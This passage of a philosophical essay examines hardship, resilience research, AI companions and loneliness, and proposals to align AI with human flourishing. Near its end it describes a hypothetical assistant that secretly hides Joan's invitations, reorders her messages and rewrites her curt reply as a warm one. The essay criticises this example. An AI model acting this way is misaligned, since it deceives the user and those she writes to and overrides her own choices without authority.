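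The pathogenic kind is the most useful addition, because it covers harm done by people trying to help. In 2007 an official inquiry reported on the sexual abuse of children in remote Aboriginal communities in Australia's Northern Territory. It traced the problem to many causes, including a history of dispossession and a lack of local services, and stressed that the communities should help solve it. The federal government declared an emergency instead. It suspended parts of the Racial Discrimination Act, sent more police, and restricted how Aboriginal families could spend their welfare payments. It also announced compulsory health checks for children, but made them voluntary after health workers objected.

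Rogers and colleagues acknowledge that the policy brought resources and that some communities welcomed parts of it. But a review board found "intense hurt and anger" at measures that other Australians would never have faced, and concluded that resistance had made the policy less effective. The children were vulnerable, and a government can't always wait for everyone to agree before protecting them, but the inquiry had already recommended working with the communities. Rogers and colleagues conclude that protection should restore people's ability to act for themselves wherever possible.

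### Depending on other people

A society can restore people's ability to act without making them independent of everyone. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), Alasdair MacIntyre criticises Aristotle for admiring self-sufficient superiority. Aristotle's great-souled man likes to do favours but is ashamed to receive them. MacIntyre thinks this attitude rests on a false picture of human life. People begin life helpless, and most need physical help again when they are old. In between, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre*, they rely on friends to question their motives and correct their reasoning.

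MacIntyre concludes that people need two sets of virtues. The first enables them to think and act for themselves. The second, the virtues of acknowledged dependence, enables them to recognise how much they need others, and to give and receive help well. Receiving help well takes gratitude, and patience with a helper who is clumsy or late.

If MacIntyre is right, a society that tried to abolish dependence would misunderstand what people are. But he also thinks some forms of dependence are harmful, because the networks in which people give and receive care also distribute power unequally, and some people use that power to dominate others.

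MacIntyre's account is less convincing about people who will never be able to give much back. In an extract from *Dependent Rational Animals* in For Work / Against Work, he says that how well the very young, the very old and the disabled are doing is an important index of how well the whole community is doing. But *Why care for the severely disabled* (2014) objects that communities built around shared practices don't naturally include people too disabled to take part in those practices. It finds three of MacIntyre's four reasons for caring for such people inadequate and the fourth incomplete.

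Nussbaum gives people's claims to care a more secure basis than MacIntyre does. As Mackenzie and colleagues explain, she locates human dignity in being a needy, mortal animal whose reason develops and changes over a lifetime, and not in reason alone. A person therefore doesn't have to contribute anything to have a claim to care. MacIntyre can still explain how people should give and receive that care.

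### Caring for a disabled adult

Suppose that Daniel, who is thirty-five, can't wash, dress or get into his wheelchair without help. He lives with his mother, Ruth, who is seventy and has looked after him all his life.

Some of Daniel's vulnerability is inherent, because his body needs help that no policy can make unnecessary, and some is situational. In a paper on disability, Wolff says people's opportunities depend on their abilities, their money and property, and the social and material structure around them. If the council puts a ramp outside the library, Daniel can use the library even though his legs are no stronger and he has no more money.

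The most urgent problem is insecurity, which leaves Daniel and Ruth unable to plan for next year. Ruth provides all of Daniel's care, so if she breaks a hip, he may not be able to get out of bed. She gave up her job to look after him and has no savings to pay anyone else.

An insurance scheme could help, depending on its rules. In 2011 Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government, proposed national disability insurance that would support people according to their needs, however their disabilities arose. Australia began introducing the scheme in 2013. Rogers and colleagues approved of most of the proposal but objected to a rule that assessors take account of what relatives could "reasonably and willingly" do without pay, which the commission called "natural supports". The commission knew that unpaid carers suffered from depression and poor health and were less likely to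 have jobs.

Under such a rule, Daniel might get less paid help *because* Ruth loves him and won't refuse to care for him. He would be left without enough help as soon as she could no longer cope, and she would have even less chance of a life of her own. Rogers and colleagues rightly count this as pathogenic vulnerability.

A better scheme would pay for carers whom Daniel helps to choose and can dismiss, and would provide a replacement when one is ill. It would also need to protect him from the carers, since some people abuse those who depend on them. Daniel would no longer depend entirely on one ageing woman, though he would still rely on other people every morning and would need patience with a new carer who buttons his shirt wrongly.

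Reliable care could also improve his relationship with Ruth. While nobody else can wash him, she has to be there whether she wants to or not. If she visits on Sundays once he has other care, he will know she came to see him. She could also stop coming, and no insurance scheme should try to prevent that.

Daniel might then decide to move into his own flat, with help only in the mornings and evenings. He could fall and lie on the floor for hours. If he understands this and has a decent alternative, the decision should be his. But if he is moving only because the one care home nearby is filthy, his position is closer to the honey collectors' than to a mountaineer's.

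### What choice leaves open

Societies can't easily decide which risks to remove by separating the ones people are forced to run from the ones they choose, because almost everyone who takes a risk chooses it in some sense. *Disadvantage* begins with an Israeli woman called Leah, whose father took a job guarding the entrance to a supermarket during the Palestinian uprising, when suicide bombers were killing such guards. Nobody made him apply, but he needed the money.

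Wolff and de-Shalit would answer that he had no reasonable alternative. That seems right, but it requires a judgment about how much a person should have to give up to stay safe, and we can't infer that judgment from his choice. The Bedouin case shows this more clearly. Even if the families had been able to move, they would have lost a place that was part of who they were. Wolff and de-Shalit take this loss seriously, while someone who moves house every two years might not.

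Free choice also doesn't show that a risk is worth running, only who should decide whether to run it. An adult who understands the dangers of smoking may be entitled to smoke, but his decision doesn't make lung cancer part of anything good, and he would be better off with a harmless cigarette.

Deferring to a person's own choices often can't settle which vulnerabilities to remove when the person is a young child. Nussbaum accepts that governments may require functionings of children, for example by making them go to school, because their opportunities as adults depend on it. Parents can follow the same principle and protect whatever a child will need to make her own choices later. This principle clearly supports fencing a pond where a young child could drown.

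It is hard to decide whether parents should protect a seven-year-old from a tree she wants to climb, or from a new friend who has already dropped two other girls. The child may get hurt, but she may also learn to judge whether a branch will hold her or to make up after a quarrel, abilities she will need as an adult. Asking what she wants won't settle it, since she may want to climb far too high. Her parents could ask what she will be glad of at thirty, but this depends partly on how they bring her up, since a cautious upbringing may make her grateful for caution.

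Parents therefore have to judge for themselves how bad the harm could be, whether the child could recover from it, and what she would miss if they kept her away. A child can't learn to climb without risking a fall, and a broken wrist heals. A father who lets his ten-year-old cross a quiet street alone may be teaching her to be careful. The Bedouin children may also have learned to be careful on their road, but that was no reason to leave the sewage in the gorge.

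## What studies find about hardship, effort and AI companions

Studies can test whether children need some hardship to grow up brave or generous, and whether adults gain anything from illness, bereavement or losing a job. They can't test whether exposure to hardship or loss is *part* of a good such as courage or friendship, because that depends on what courage and friendship are. Even if a survey found that soldiers came home from a war no braver than before, courage would still require danger.

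The studies also measure different things. Hardship is something bad that has already happened to a person, such as a divorce or a flood. Effort is the work a person puts into a goal, and friction is the difficulty they meet on the way. Exposure to luck means being open to a loss that may never come. A climber on an indoor wall with a good rope works hard but risks very little, while a man who puts all his savings into one company's shares risks a great deal without doing any work. Nearly all the research is about hardship or effort, so it bears on exposure to luck only indirectly.

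### Does some hardship make people stronger?

The best-known evidence that it does comes from a survey of 2,398 American adults. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Us*, Seery, Holman and Silver (2010) asked them about 37 kinds of bad event, including assaults, floods, bereavements and their parents' divorce, and counted up to four instances of each. The average total was between seven and eight, and 194 people (about 8 per cent) reported none.

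Over the next two years the participants answered questions about their general distress, their satisfaction with life, how far poor health interfered with their work and social lives, and any symptoms of posttraumatic stress connected with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Overall, people who had been through more bad events were worse off on all four measures. But people who had been through a few did better than people who had been through many or none. Those who reported between two and four tended to do best.

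For distress, the fitted curve was roughly:

predicted distress = constant − 0.227A + 0.101A²

Here A is lifetime adversity on a transformed scale, with zero for people who reported no bad events, and both quantities are in standard deviations. As A increases, predicted distress falls until A is about 1.1, then rises more and more steeply.

Seery and colleagues also asked people what had happened to them in the previous six months. Recent misfortunes did less damage to people with a low level of earlier adversity than to people with none or a lot. The researchers explain this as toughening, in which someone who copes with a manageable setback and then has time to recover becomes more confident about coping with the next one.

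They cite some support from experiments on animals. Young monkeys that went through occasional stress later coped better with new kinds of stress than monkeys that had been spared it. In another experiment, infant monkeys that could control the delivery of their food and water grew up less fearful than monkeys that could not. The second result suggests that young animals may gain confidence from having some control over their lives, whether or not anything bad happens to them.

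The case for a benefit in humans depends heavily on the 194 people who reported no bad events, and they may be unusual. Their average age was 44, by which time most people have lost somebody close or had a serious illness in the family. Some may have forgotten events or hurried through the list. They scored lower on conscientiousness and emotional stability than people with two to four events, and lower conscientiousness would fit with careless answering. The curve remained after Seery and colleagues adjusted for personality, income, health and other differences. But when they used untransformed scores, the initial improvement was no longer statistically significant for distress, though it still was for the other three measures. They acknowledge that their data cannot establish causation.

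Some later research has similar findings. *Steeling or Sensitizing?* (Kok, Twisk and colleagues, 2021) used sixteen years of data on 2,069 older people in the Netherlands. The more bad events these people had been through, the less a new one added to their symptoms of depression, an effect known as "steeling".

But people with more bad events behind them also had more symptoms of depression overall. Because the researchers analysed the logarithm of the depression score, a rise from 5 to 10 counted the same as a rise from 10 to 20, so a new misfortune had to add more symptoms to someone who already had many in order to show the same effect. Some of the apparent steeling may therefore come from the scale. People who felt more in control of their lives also showed *less* steeling, which is hard to reconcile with the toughening theory. Kok and colleagues tentatively suggest that accepting the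 limits of one's control may help.

*Resilience, Life Events, and Well-Being During Midlife* reports a pattern that its authors consider a replication of Seery's. The medium-resilience group had been through the fewest negative events, averaging 3.71, compared with 4.53 for the highly resilient group and 5.84 for the least resilient. However, the least resilient group contained only 19 people.

Several other studies found no benefit. *Sensitization or inoculation* used two large American samples to test whether early adversity weakens the link between stress and personality in adulthood. Nearly all its results were null. The exception went against the toughening theory, since chronic stress was most closely tied to neuroticism in people with a moderate amount of early adversity. *Childhood adversities and home atmosphere as determinants of resilience in old age* found that people in a Finnish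 cohort who had more adversity in childhood were less resilient in old age. *Introducing two types of psychological resilience* found that a curve fitted its data no better than a straight line.

Research on children is mixed. *Strength-based steeling effects in cascades of parenting adversity* describes a study in which adolescents were least distressed when their parents were under moderate stress. This held when the researchers measured both at the same time, but not when they used parents' stress to predict how the adolescents were doing later.

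In a study of 1,275 Chinese civil servants, *The association between cumulative distal and proximal adversity with depression and anxiety*, any benefit from a little adversity was small compared with the harm from a lot. People with one adverse event had an average depression score of 3.24, against 3.82 for people with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. People with seven or more averaged 17.04.

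The evidence that a lot of hardship harms people is much stronger than the evidence that a little helps them. Even if Seery's curve is right, it gives no reason to add hardship to most people's lives. More than two thirds of the Americans in the study had been through five or more bad events, which is past the range where people did best. If the curve reflects cause and effect, most of them would have been better off with fewer.

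Simply counting hardships also treats very different events alike. Seery and colleagues cite research in which a second divorce lowered people's life satisfaction less than the first, whereas repeated unemployment lowered it further each time. Perhaps people learn something from a divorce that helps them through the next one. They probably learn less that is useful from losing a job for the third time.

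### Reported growth and measured growth

Many people say that a disaster changed them for the better, for example by bringing them closer to their families or showing them how strong they were. Psychologists call this posttraumatic growth, and in one review between 58 and 83 per cent of survivors reported some.

Most of this research uses a questionnaire called the Posttraumatic Growth Inventory, which asks people how much they have changed because of what happened. Science News' *The idea that many people grow following trauma may be a myth* reports a basic criticism of it. The original version allows only for positive changes, so the worst answer anyone can give is that nothing changed. A man whose accident left him bitter and friendless would get the same score as one whose accident hardly affected him.

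The questions are also hard to answer accurately. People have to judge how close they are to their friends now, remember how close they were before the event, and decide how much of the change was due to the event rather than to everything else that happened in those years.

A better method is to measure people before and after a trauma. Frazier and colleagues (2009), in *Does self-reported posttraumatic growth reflect genuine positive change?*, tested undergraduates twice, two months apart, and 122 of them went through a trauma in between. Their scores on the growth inventory were generally unrelated to the change measured between the two tests. Students who reported more growth tended to have become more distressed, while those who had measurably grown tended to have become less distressed. Students who reported more growth also tended to look for the good side of bad events, so some may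 have told themselves they had grown as a way of coping.

Two months is not long, and a student might need years to learn from a parent's death. But Boals, Bedford and Callahan (2019), in *Perceptions of Change after a Trauma and Perceived Posttraumatic Growth*, found a similar mismatch among 64 students. At the end of term, they also had the students rate how they had been functioning at the beginning, and compared these ratings with the ones the students had given at the time. Change estimated in this way did match measured change. People may therefore remember quite well how they used to be, but misjudge how much a trauma has improved them when asked directly.

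In *Does Perceived Posttraumatic Growth Predict Observed Changes*, Gangel, Kemmerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether believing that one has grown helps a person to grow later, as it might if a widower who thinks grief has made him kinder tries to live up to the idea. People who believed they had grown were no more likely to improve afterwards. The study followed 804 midlife adults who had been through a major negative event in the past year. Over six months they completed three rounds of questionnaires and answered short surveys twice a day for weeks at a time, giving more than 32,000 reports.

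*Does Growth Require Suffering?* (Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann, 2018) is the largest summary of the before-and-after evidence, combining 122 studies that followed 98,436 people over time. It distinguishes growth from recovery. A father who loses his only child may withdraw from his friends and later repair those friendships. This counts as growth only if the friendships become better than they were before the child died.

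The studies found some gains in self-esteem, relationships and sense of mastery after both good and bad events, but none in meaning or spirituality. They found no general evidence that bad events had the stronger effect. In most of the studies with a control group, people who had been through the event changed no more than those who had not. People often become more confident as they get older, so someone who divorces at thirty may credit the divorce for changes that would have happened over the next ten years anyway.

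These results are averages, so they don't show that everyone who reports growth is mistaken. Some people do leave a bad marriage or take up nursing after an illness, and their friends can see the difference. But the results undermine any argument that people need to suffer to mature, since they suggest that having a baby does as much for someone's character as surviving a car crash.

### How far people recover

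Another defence of hardship is that it does no lasting harm. According to set-point theory, everyone has a usual level of happiness, set largely by temperament, and returns to it after both good and bad events. If this were true of every misfortune, protecting people from bad luck would matter much less than it seems to.

Richard Lucas argues in *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* (2007) that set-point theory is only partly right. He used large surveys that question the same people year after year, so they record how satisfied people were before a major life event. The Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness* describes his work with German and British data. The lift in happiness from marrying disappears within a couple of years. Most people also adapt to the death of a husband or wife, but this takes about seven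 years on average. Unemployment and disability have more lasting effects. Ed Diener and colleagues, in a passage that appears in *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?*, also say that people did not fully adapt to unemployment or severe disability "even after many years".

The effects of unemployment can last long after people find work again. *The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction* follows 355 East Germans who were in their teens when their country's economy collapsed. By the age of 23, half of them had been affected by unemployment. Twenty years later only 2 per cent were out of work, but those who had ever been unemployed were still less satisfied with their lives than those who had not. Some of the gap may be due to other differences between the groups, such as poor health, which can both put people out of work and make them less satisfied with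 their lives.

In a more recent study of disability, *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?*, Kohler and Vanhoutte (2025) used data on more than 3,500 older Europeans to examine people who had begun to have difficulty with at least one everyday activity, such as washing or dressing. Mood, satisfaction with life and quality of life all fell substantially when the difficulty began.

The pattern fits Aristotle's view that people recover slowly from great misfortunes, if at all, although life satisfaction is not the same as flourishing. A Stoic can reply that surveys record only how people feel about their lives and that most people are mistaken about what is good for them, which no survey could refute.

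When people's life satisfaction recovers after a loss, this shows that they can live well without what they lost, but not that the loss was unimportant. A widow whose satisfaction has returned to its old level after seven years may like her new life, with a choir and a part-time job, and still think that she lost something irreplaceable.

### Effort and meaning

Unlike a hardship such as bereavement, effort is something people often choose and can usually stop, as when they run a marathon. So even if trauma rarely improves anyone, difficult tasks might.

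In *Against frictionless AI*, Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) argue that hardship and effort benefit people, and that artificial intelligence threatens to remove them. Their article is a commentary, which reports no new experiments and selects other people's findings to support its case. They argue that struggling to recall and reorganise information helps people understand and remember it, and that AI removes this struggle by supplying ready-made answers. They cite evidence that people who write with AI find it hard to recall what they wrote, learn fewer skills, and perform worse when they lose access to the AI.

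They also argue that effort makes activities meaningful, relying mainly on a 2025 article by Campbell, Wang and Inzlicht. The article found that people saw more purpose even in pointless tasks when these became harder. The relation between effort and meaning followed an inverted U, in which moderate difficulty increased meaning and too much overwhelmed people. People also found prose they had written themselves more meaningful than prose ChatGPT had helped them write, and they wanted as much money for their own mediocre writing as for the more polished version.

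This evidence shows that effort affects how meaningful an activity *seems*, but not that it makes the activity more worthwhile. The same distinction arose over whether immortals would stop seeing things as valuable. Someone who sees more purpose in a pointless task just because it has become harder may be mistaken, perhaps because she assumes that anything so tiring must have a point. The evidence about learning is better support for Zohar and colleagues, because a student who can write a good paragraph without help really has gained something.

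#### The washing-machine objection

Zohar and colleagues recognize that their argument for the value of friction might apply too broadly. Washing machines, power steering and spellcheckers also save effort, and hardly anyone wants to go back to scrubbing sheets by hand.

They argue that AI removes effort from intellectual and creative work, while most earlier machines removed it from physical or clerical work. They also argue that earlier machines removed friction that taught people very little, but AI also removes friction that helps them learn and think critically.

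Their second answer is much better than the first. Physical work such as gardening can be as rewarding as intellectual work, and plenty of intellectual work is drudgery. An AI that sorts five hundred receipts for an accountant spares him a chore, just as a washing machine does. What matters is whether the difficulty does the person any good, which depends partly on what they are trying to achieve. A retired engineer learning Italian for pleasure loses most of the benefit if a chatbot does his exercises, but if he only wants to complain to an Italian hotel about his bill, he loses nothing by having it translate the letter.

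Zohar and colleagues accept something like this, saying that older people who already have the relevant skills can use AI to save time, while young people may miss the experiences that would have taught them those skills. Teachers still ask pupils to show their working even though calculators exist. This distinction between older and young people makes the argument more reasonable but less distinctive, since few people ever thought students should have a machine write their essays.

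None of this concerns exposure to luck. A pupil can struggle with an equation in a warm classroom, with a patient teacher and nothing to lose. If moderate effort is what people need, a society could give them plenty of opportunities for it while making everyone's health, home and income as secure as possible.

### Is loneliness a useful signal?

Zohar and colleagues extend their argument from work to relationships, where effort and exposure are harder to separate. Friends disagree with us, need help at inconvenient times and sometimes let us down. AI companions, chatbots that people use for company or romance, are always available and agree with nearly everything. Zohar and colleagues worry that this easier company will crowd out human relationships.

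They think loneliness is useful because, like hunger or physical pain, it signals that something needs attention. It prompts people to ring a friend they haven't seen for months, accept an invitation they would normally decline, or try harder with the people already around them. A companion that takes the feeling away may therefore leave the problem in place. Bloom made the same argument in *The New Yorker* in 2025. According to Pereira (2025) in *In the News*, he compared loneliness there to a toothache of the soul.

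Comparing loneliness to hunger also shows the limits of the argument, because hunger is useful only to someone who can get food. Zohar and colleagues recognise this and make an exception for people who did not choose their isolation, such as an 85-year-old widow with no family or friends, or someone whose disability keeps them at home. They say it would be cruel to deny such people an AI companion. In a 2025 Nautilus interview, *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?*, Bloom gives the example of an 80-year-old man with dementia whom nobody visits. A chatbot would talk to him for hours, however often he repeated himself.

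Loneliness also doesn't always lead people who have options to go out and meet others. Some stay in and scroll through photographs of parties. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes research on social media that found a vicious circle, in which lonely people spend more time online, compare themselves with others and become lonelier. Some relief from loneliness might make it easier for people in this circle to go out.

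If loneliness is valuable as a signal, it is valuable only because it leads people to seek company, so someone with good friends has no reason to want to feel lonely now and then. The real loss from relying on an agreeable machine would be the friends themselves, including their objections. Bloom told Nautilus that people benefit from friends who disagree with them and don't listen to every story they tell. He worries most about the young, who are still learning how to get on with others.

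In an experiment that Zohar and colleagues mention, participants rated sympathetic messages from an AI more highly than messages from humans, and the AI's messages made them feel more cared for. The ratings dropped when participants learned that an AI had written the messages. Since the words were equally kind either way, people seem to care who is being kind to them as well as what is said.

People also take fewer social risks with a machine. Qi and Zhao (2026), in *Social friction vs. cognitive efficiency*, compared 30,000 turns of dialogue from a chatbot site and from Stack Exchange, a group of public question-and-answer forums. On the forums people hedged and were polite. With the chatbot they almost never did either, and gave orders instead. Qi and Zhao fear that people who get used to this will lose patience with human beings, but their data can't show that. Some of the difference may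 come from the forums' rules, which require people to explain what they have already tried. Most people are also less polite to a search engine than to a librarian, and this hasn't made them ruder to librarians.

### A four-week trial of chatbots

Experiments can directly test whether talking to an AI makes people less lonely. Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which even brief use of a chatbot reduced loneliness, but also research suggesting that some users withdraw from other people or come to depend on the chatbot. Their own study is larger and longer than a typical laboratory experiment. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran it with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

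Researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, using GPT-4o, which much more capable models have since replaced. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, each combining a mode of conversation with a type of topic. The modes were text, a neutral voice and a more expressive, emotionally engaging voice. Participants talked about whatever they liked, a set personal topic, such as what they were most grateful for, or a set impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

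On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. Neither change is strong evidence about the effects of chatbots, because every group used one. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year might have caused the same changes.

The comparisons between groups are more informative because participants were assigned at random. With time spent chatting held constant, people who used either voice were a little less lonely than those who typed, and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also less dependent. The lower dependence is surprising, since intimate conversations with a machine might seem the most likely to create it. Perhaps these participants felt lonelier because talking about their lives reminded them of who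 was missing. All these effects were small. For loneliness, scored from 1 to 4, the coefficients were between 0.03 and 0.04.

The finding most relevant to Bloom's worry is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier, saw less of other people, and depended on it more. The advantages of the voice versions also disappeared with heavy use, and heavy users of the neutral voice saw less of other people than heavy users of text.

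But nobody assigned participants to be heavy or light users. Fang and colleagues allowed for how lonely each person was at the start, though not for events during the month. If a woman's best friend moved away in the second week, she might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT for longer. We would expect the same result if chatbots replace friends, if people turn to chatbots when friends are scarce, or if both happen.

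The trial also provides little evidence about the people for whom companions matter most. Participants spent an average of only 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour. The chatbot was ChatGPT, a general assistant, and 71.5 per cent of participants had never used a companion app. Participants were moderately lonely at the start, so we can't infer from the results how a companion would affect Bloom's man with dementia or a teenager with no friends at school.

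The text version of the chatbot often encouraged users to spend time with other people. By the researchers' automated count, 23 per cent of its messages reminded users of the value of human connection, and about 15 per cent suggested social activities. Text users still became more dependent on the chatbot than voice users did. Advice to see friends may not help lonely people much when it comes from a chatbot that is easier to talk to than their friends.

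### Losing a companion

People can lose AI companions, even though the companions don't die, move abroad or fall in love with someone else. In February 2023 the company behind Replika, a popular companion app, stopped its chatbots from doing erotic role-play. Many users said a partner they had known for years had turned cold overnight, and some described what they felt as grief.

Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence with a questionnaire that covered, among other things, how distressed people felt when separated from the chatbot. After a week, the average score was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Most people who chat with an assistant for five minutes a day would probably get over losing it quite easily. Dependence was higher among people who had used companion apps before. Fang and colleagues also cite research on Replika users who came to see the chatbot as having its own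 needs and emotions, which they felt they had to look after.

The grief was real even if the companion felt nothing. A Stoic might say that Replika's users were foolish to care so much about something outside their control, but people say the same about many attachments that turn out well. A friend leaves because she has a mind of her own, whereas these users lost their companions through a company's decision. The risk of that decision came with the companionship but added nothing to its value.

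## Would an AI that protects people from bad luck erode these goods?

Engineers could design an AI to prevent losses as well as to provide company. It might detect an illness early, keep its users out of debt, or step in when a friendship was failing. Most people would be glad of some of this help, but the earlier arguments about friendship and courage give a reason to worry about it:

1. Some goods, including friendship and courage, need exposure to loss or harm.
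2. An AI that aimed at people's flourishing would reduce their exposure.
3. It would reduce the exposure that these goods need, as well as the exposure that they don't.
4. The gain in safety would not make up for the damage to these goods.
5. So an AI that aimed at people's flourishing would make their lives worse.

An AI designed to help people flourish would fail at its purpose if it eroded these goods. The worry is therefore about designers who misunderstand flourishing, or who understand it but can measure only part of it.

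Friendship and courage both need some exposure to risk, but friendship gives a much stronger reason to think that a protective AI would erode these goods. An AI that removed dangers would leave people with fewer occasions for courage, but that is no more regrettable than fireproofing a city. If it took away a friend's freedom, it would damage the friendship, which people want for its own sake.

### Two proposals to aim AI at flourishing

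Researchers have already proposed building AI systems with this aim. Some of them work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, though they write in their own names. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, has concentrated on preventing harm, much as twentieth-century psychology studied mental illness far more than what makes a life go well. An assistant can obey every safety rule and still flatter people or waste their time. The researchers want developers to promote flourishing at every stage, from choosing training data to deciding how an assistant uses its memory. An assistant that kept track of someone's goals for years could give those goals more weight than a passing impulse.

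Laukkonen and colleagues want flourishing to be "user-authored", meaning that individuals and communities decide what a system should help them achieve. Suppose a man asks his assistant to block gambling sites on his phone. He has authorised it to hold him to his own goal. If the company behind the assistant blocked the sites without asking him, it would be choosing his goals for him. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that positive alignment could easily become paternalism of this sort, especially if systems steer people covertly or treat well-being as a single quantity to maximise. They therefore propose spreading authority among many institutions and letting people choose between competing sets of values. A parent, for example, could buy a set designed for home schooling from an educational charity.

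Laukkonen and colleagues come closest to discussing goods that need risk when they say that flourishing lives may include "struggle, moral conflict, identity formation and sometimes even suffering". But neither struggle nor suffering is the same as exposure to loss. They also want researchers to test whether an AI acts as a scaffold, which helps people develop, or as a crutch, which makes them dependent. Such tests would show whether people were losing skills, but not whether their friends were still free to leave.

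Letting users decide protects some of these goods indirectly, since a climber can tell her assistant that she means to go on climbing. It works less well for friendship, because a friendship depends on the choices of two people. If Maria, from the earlier example, asks her assistant to make sure that Joan never drifts away, Joan has not agreed to this.

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, go further. They propose flourishing as a "governing objective function" for AI, meaning the quantity that engineers design a system to maximise. They divide it into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, and combine the six scores:

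F = ω₁PW + ω₂EW + ω₃FW + ω₄RW + ω₅SW + ω₆PLW

Each ω is a weight that reflects a society's priorities, and the weights add up to 1. An AI system would then maximise:

R = αΠ + βF

Here Π is a conventional target, such as profit or the time people spend using a product. Ruan and colleagues say that as AI makes goods abundant, β should approach 1 and flourishing should become the dominant aim. (Presumably α has to shrink too, or profit could still dominate.)

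They think the framework still needs testing and democratic control, so nobody should simply hand this formula to a machine. As safeguards, they propose that an organisation should normally expand its use of an AI system only if the system raises flourishing overall, leaves no dimension below an agreed threshold, and imposes no unacceptable loss on any group. The result should also hold under different weights, and no feasible alternative should do better. In their hypothetical example, a firm's AI raises output by 15 per cent and cuts errors by 12 per cent but leaves workers with less autonomy and less meaning in their work, so the firm would have to redesign the system.

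Their list of indicators still favours safety. Injuries at work count against physical well-being, and being able to withstand a financial shock is part of financial well-being. They start from the Harvard researcher Tyler VanderWeele's account of flourishing, in which character is one of six domains. Their own account has no separate dimension for character and does not list courage, although it includes moral agency as one indicator of spiritual well-being.

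In an invented example with six equal weights, an AI keeps a climber away from dangerous mountains. Her physical score rises from 6 to 8, while her spiritual score, which includes meaning and purpose, falls from 8 to 7. F rises by 2/6 − 1/6, or about 0.17, and both scores are still well above the threshold if it is 5 for each dimension. By this measure the AI has improved her life, even though it has taken away what she cared about most.

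Ruan and colleagues could reply that their other safeguards would catch the mistake. F falls if spiritual well-being has more than twice the weight of physical well-being, so the result depends on the weights. A better avalanche forecast might also raise the climber's physical score without lowering any other, which would make it a better design than keeping her at home. This is a good reply, but it works only because the climber knows what she has lost and can report it.

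### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Anthropic also uses its document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), to train its model Claude. The company wants Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic or dishonest.

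They consider reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve needs a different kind of help. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too. Users also have the right to make decisions about their own lives. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants to fix a program, it can object, but it should then fix it the user's way.

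Reflective endorsement is a sensible test of reliance, but somebody has to predict what the person would endorse, and that prediction could become an excuse for overruling them. OpenAI has tried to guard against this in its Model Spec, revised in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists human agency among its five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

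OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). A model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that a model should warn people who are being foolish and then let them be foolish. He also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. The angry email is a fairly easy case, since rereading it takes the sender a minute. It is harder to say how strongly a model should press its doubts on a climber about to set out in bad weather.

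OpenAI also tests its models for emotional reliance. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for this after the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on recognising distress and guiding people towards real-world support.

If models behave as these companies intend, they will reduce people's exposure to bad luck mainly with those people's agreement. But Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as intended, and Ruan and colleagues note that companies profit from keeping users engaged. We should therefore expect AI to reduce people's exposure a good deal, sometimes in ways nobody has thought through. Whether friendship and courage suffer depends on which kinds of exposure it removes.

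### Cars and incomes

A city should welcome driverless cars if they would injure far fewer people than the human drivers they replace. The only goods at stake are the pleasure and skill of driving, which enthusiasts could keep up on a track. Friendships don't depend on the danger of road accidents, and pedestrians never chose that risk. The cars would also spare people some bad moral luck, such as that of a driver who forgets to have his brakes checked and happens to kill a child.

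Income insurance is a slightly harder case. A scheme could use AI to detect when a person's earnings fall and make up most of the difference within days. This would remove the danger of sliding into poverty after losing a job, but it might weaken the closeness of people who get one another through hard times. A family that no longer needs loans from its neighbours may see less of them.

This could happen, but poverty is a bad way to keep neighbours close. People with secure incomes can still look after one another's children, and it is clearer that they do so by choice. They also have more to give. Insurance can also encourage people to take worthwhile risks. A nurse who could still pay her rent if she were fired is more likely to report that her hospital is falsifying its records. She may need less courage than a nurse with no insurance, but patients are better off if more nurses speak up.

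The scheme is worth having, provided it insures people in the lives they choose. But an insurer could use AI to cut its costs by steering people away from insecure work, for example by raising an actor's premiums until he gave up the theatre. This would protect him from poverty, but it would also take away his choice of work.

### Friends and companions

Now suppose Joan has an AI assistant that manages her messages and her diary. It detects that she is seeing less of Maria and starts to intervene without telling either of them. It moves Maria's messages to the top of the list and hides invitations from other people. When Joan writes a curt reply, it sends a warm one instead. The two women keep meeting every week.

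By removing Maria's exposure to Joan's losing interest, the assistant puts the friendship itself at risk. As with the friend who cannot leave, Joan's regard for Maria no longer explains why she stays. Maria reads affection that Joan did not express, and Joan spends her evenings with someone she might no longer choose. The invented figures given earlier for a friendship covered only one friend's gains and losses, so they omitted what the constrained friend loses. A lonely person might accept a friend who couldn't leave, but that wouldn't make it fair to the friend.

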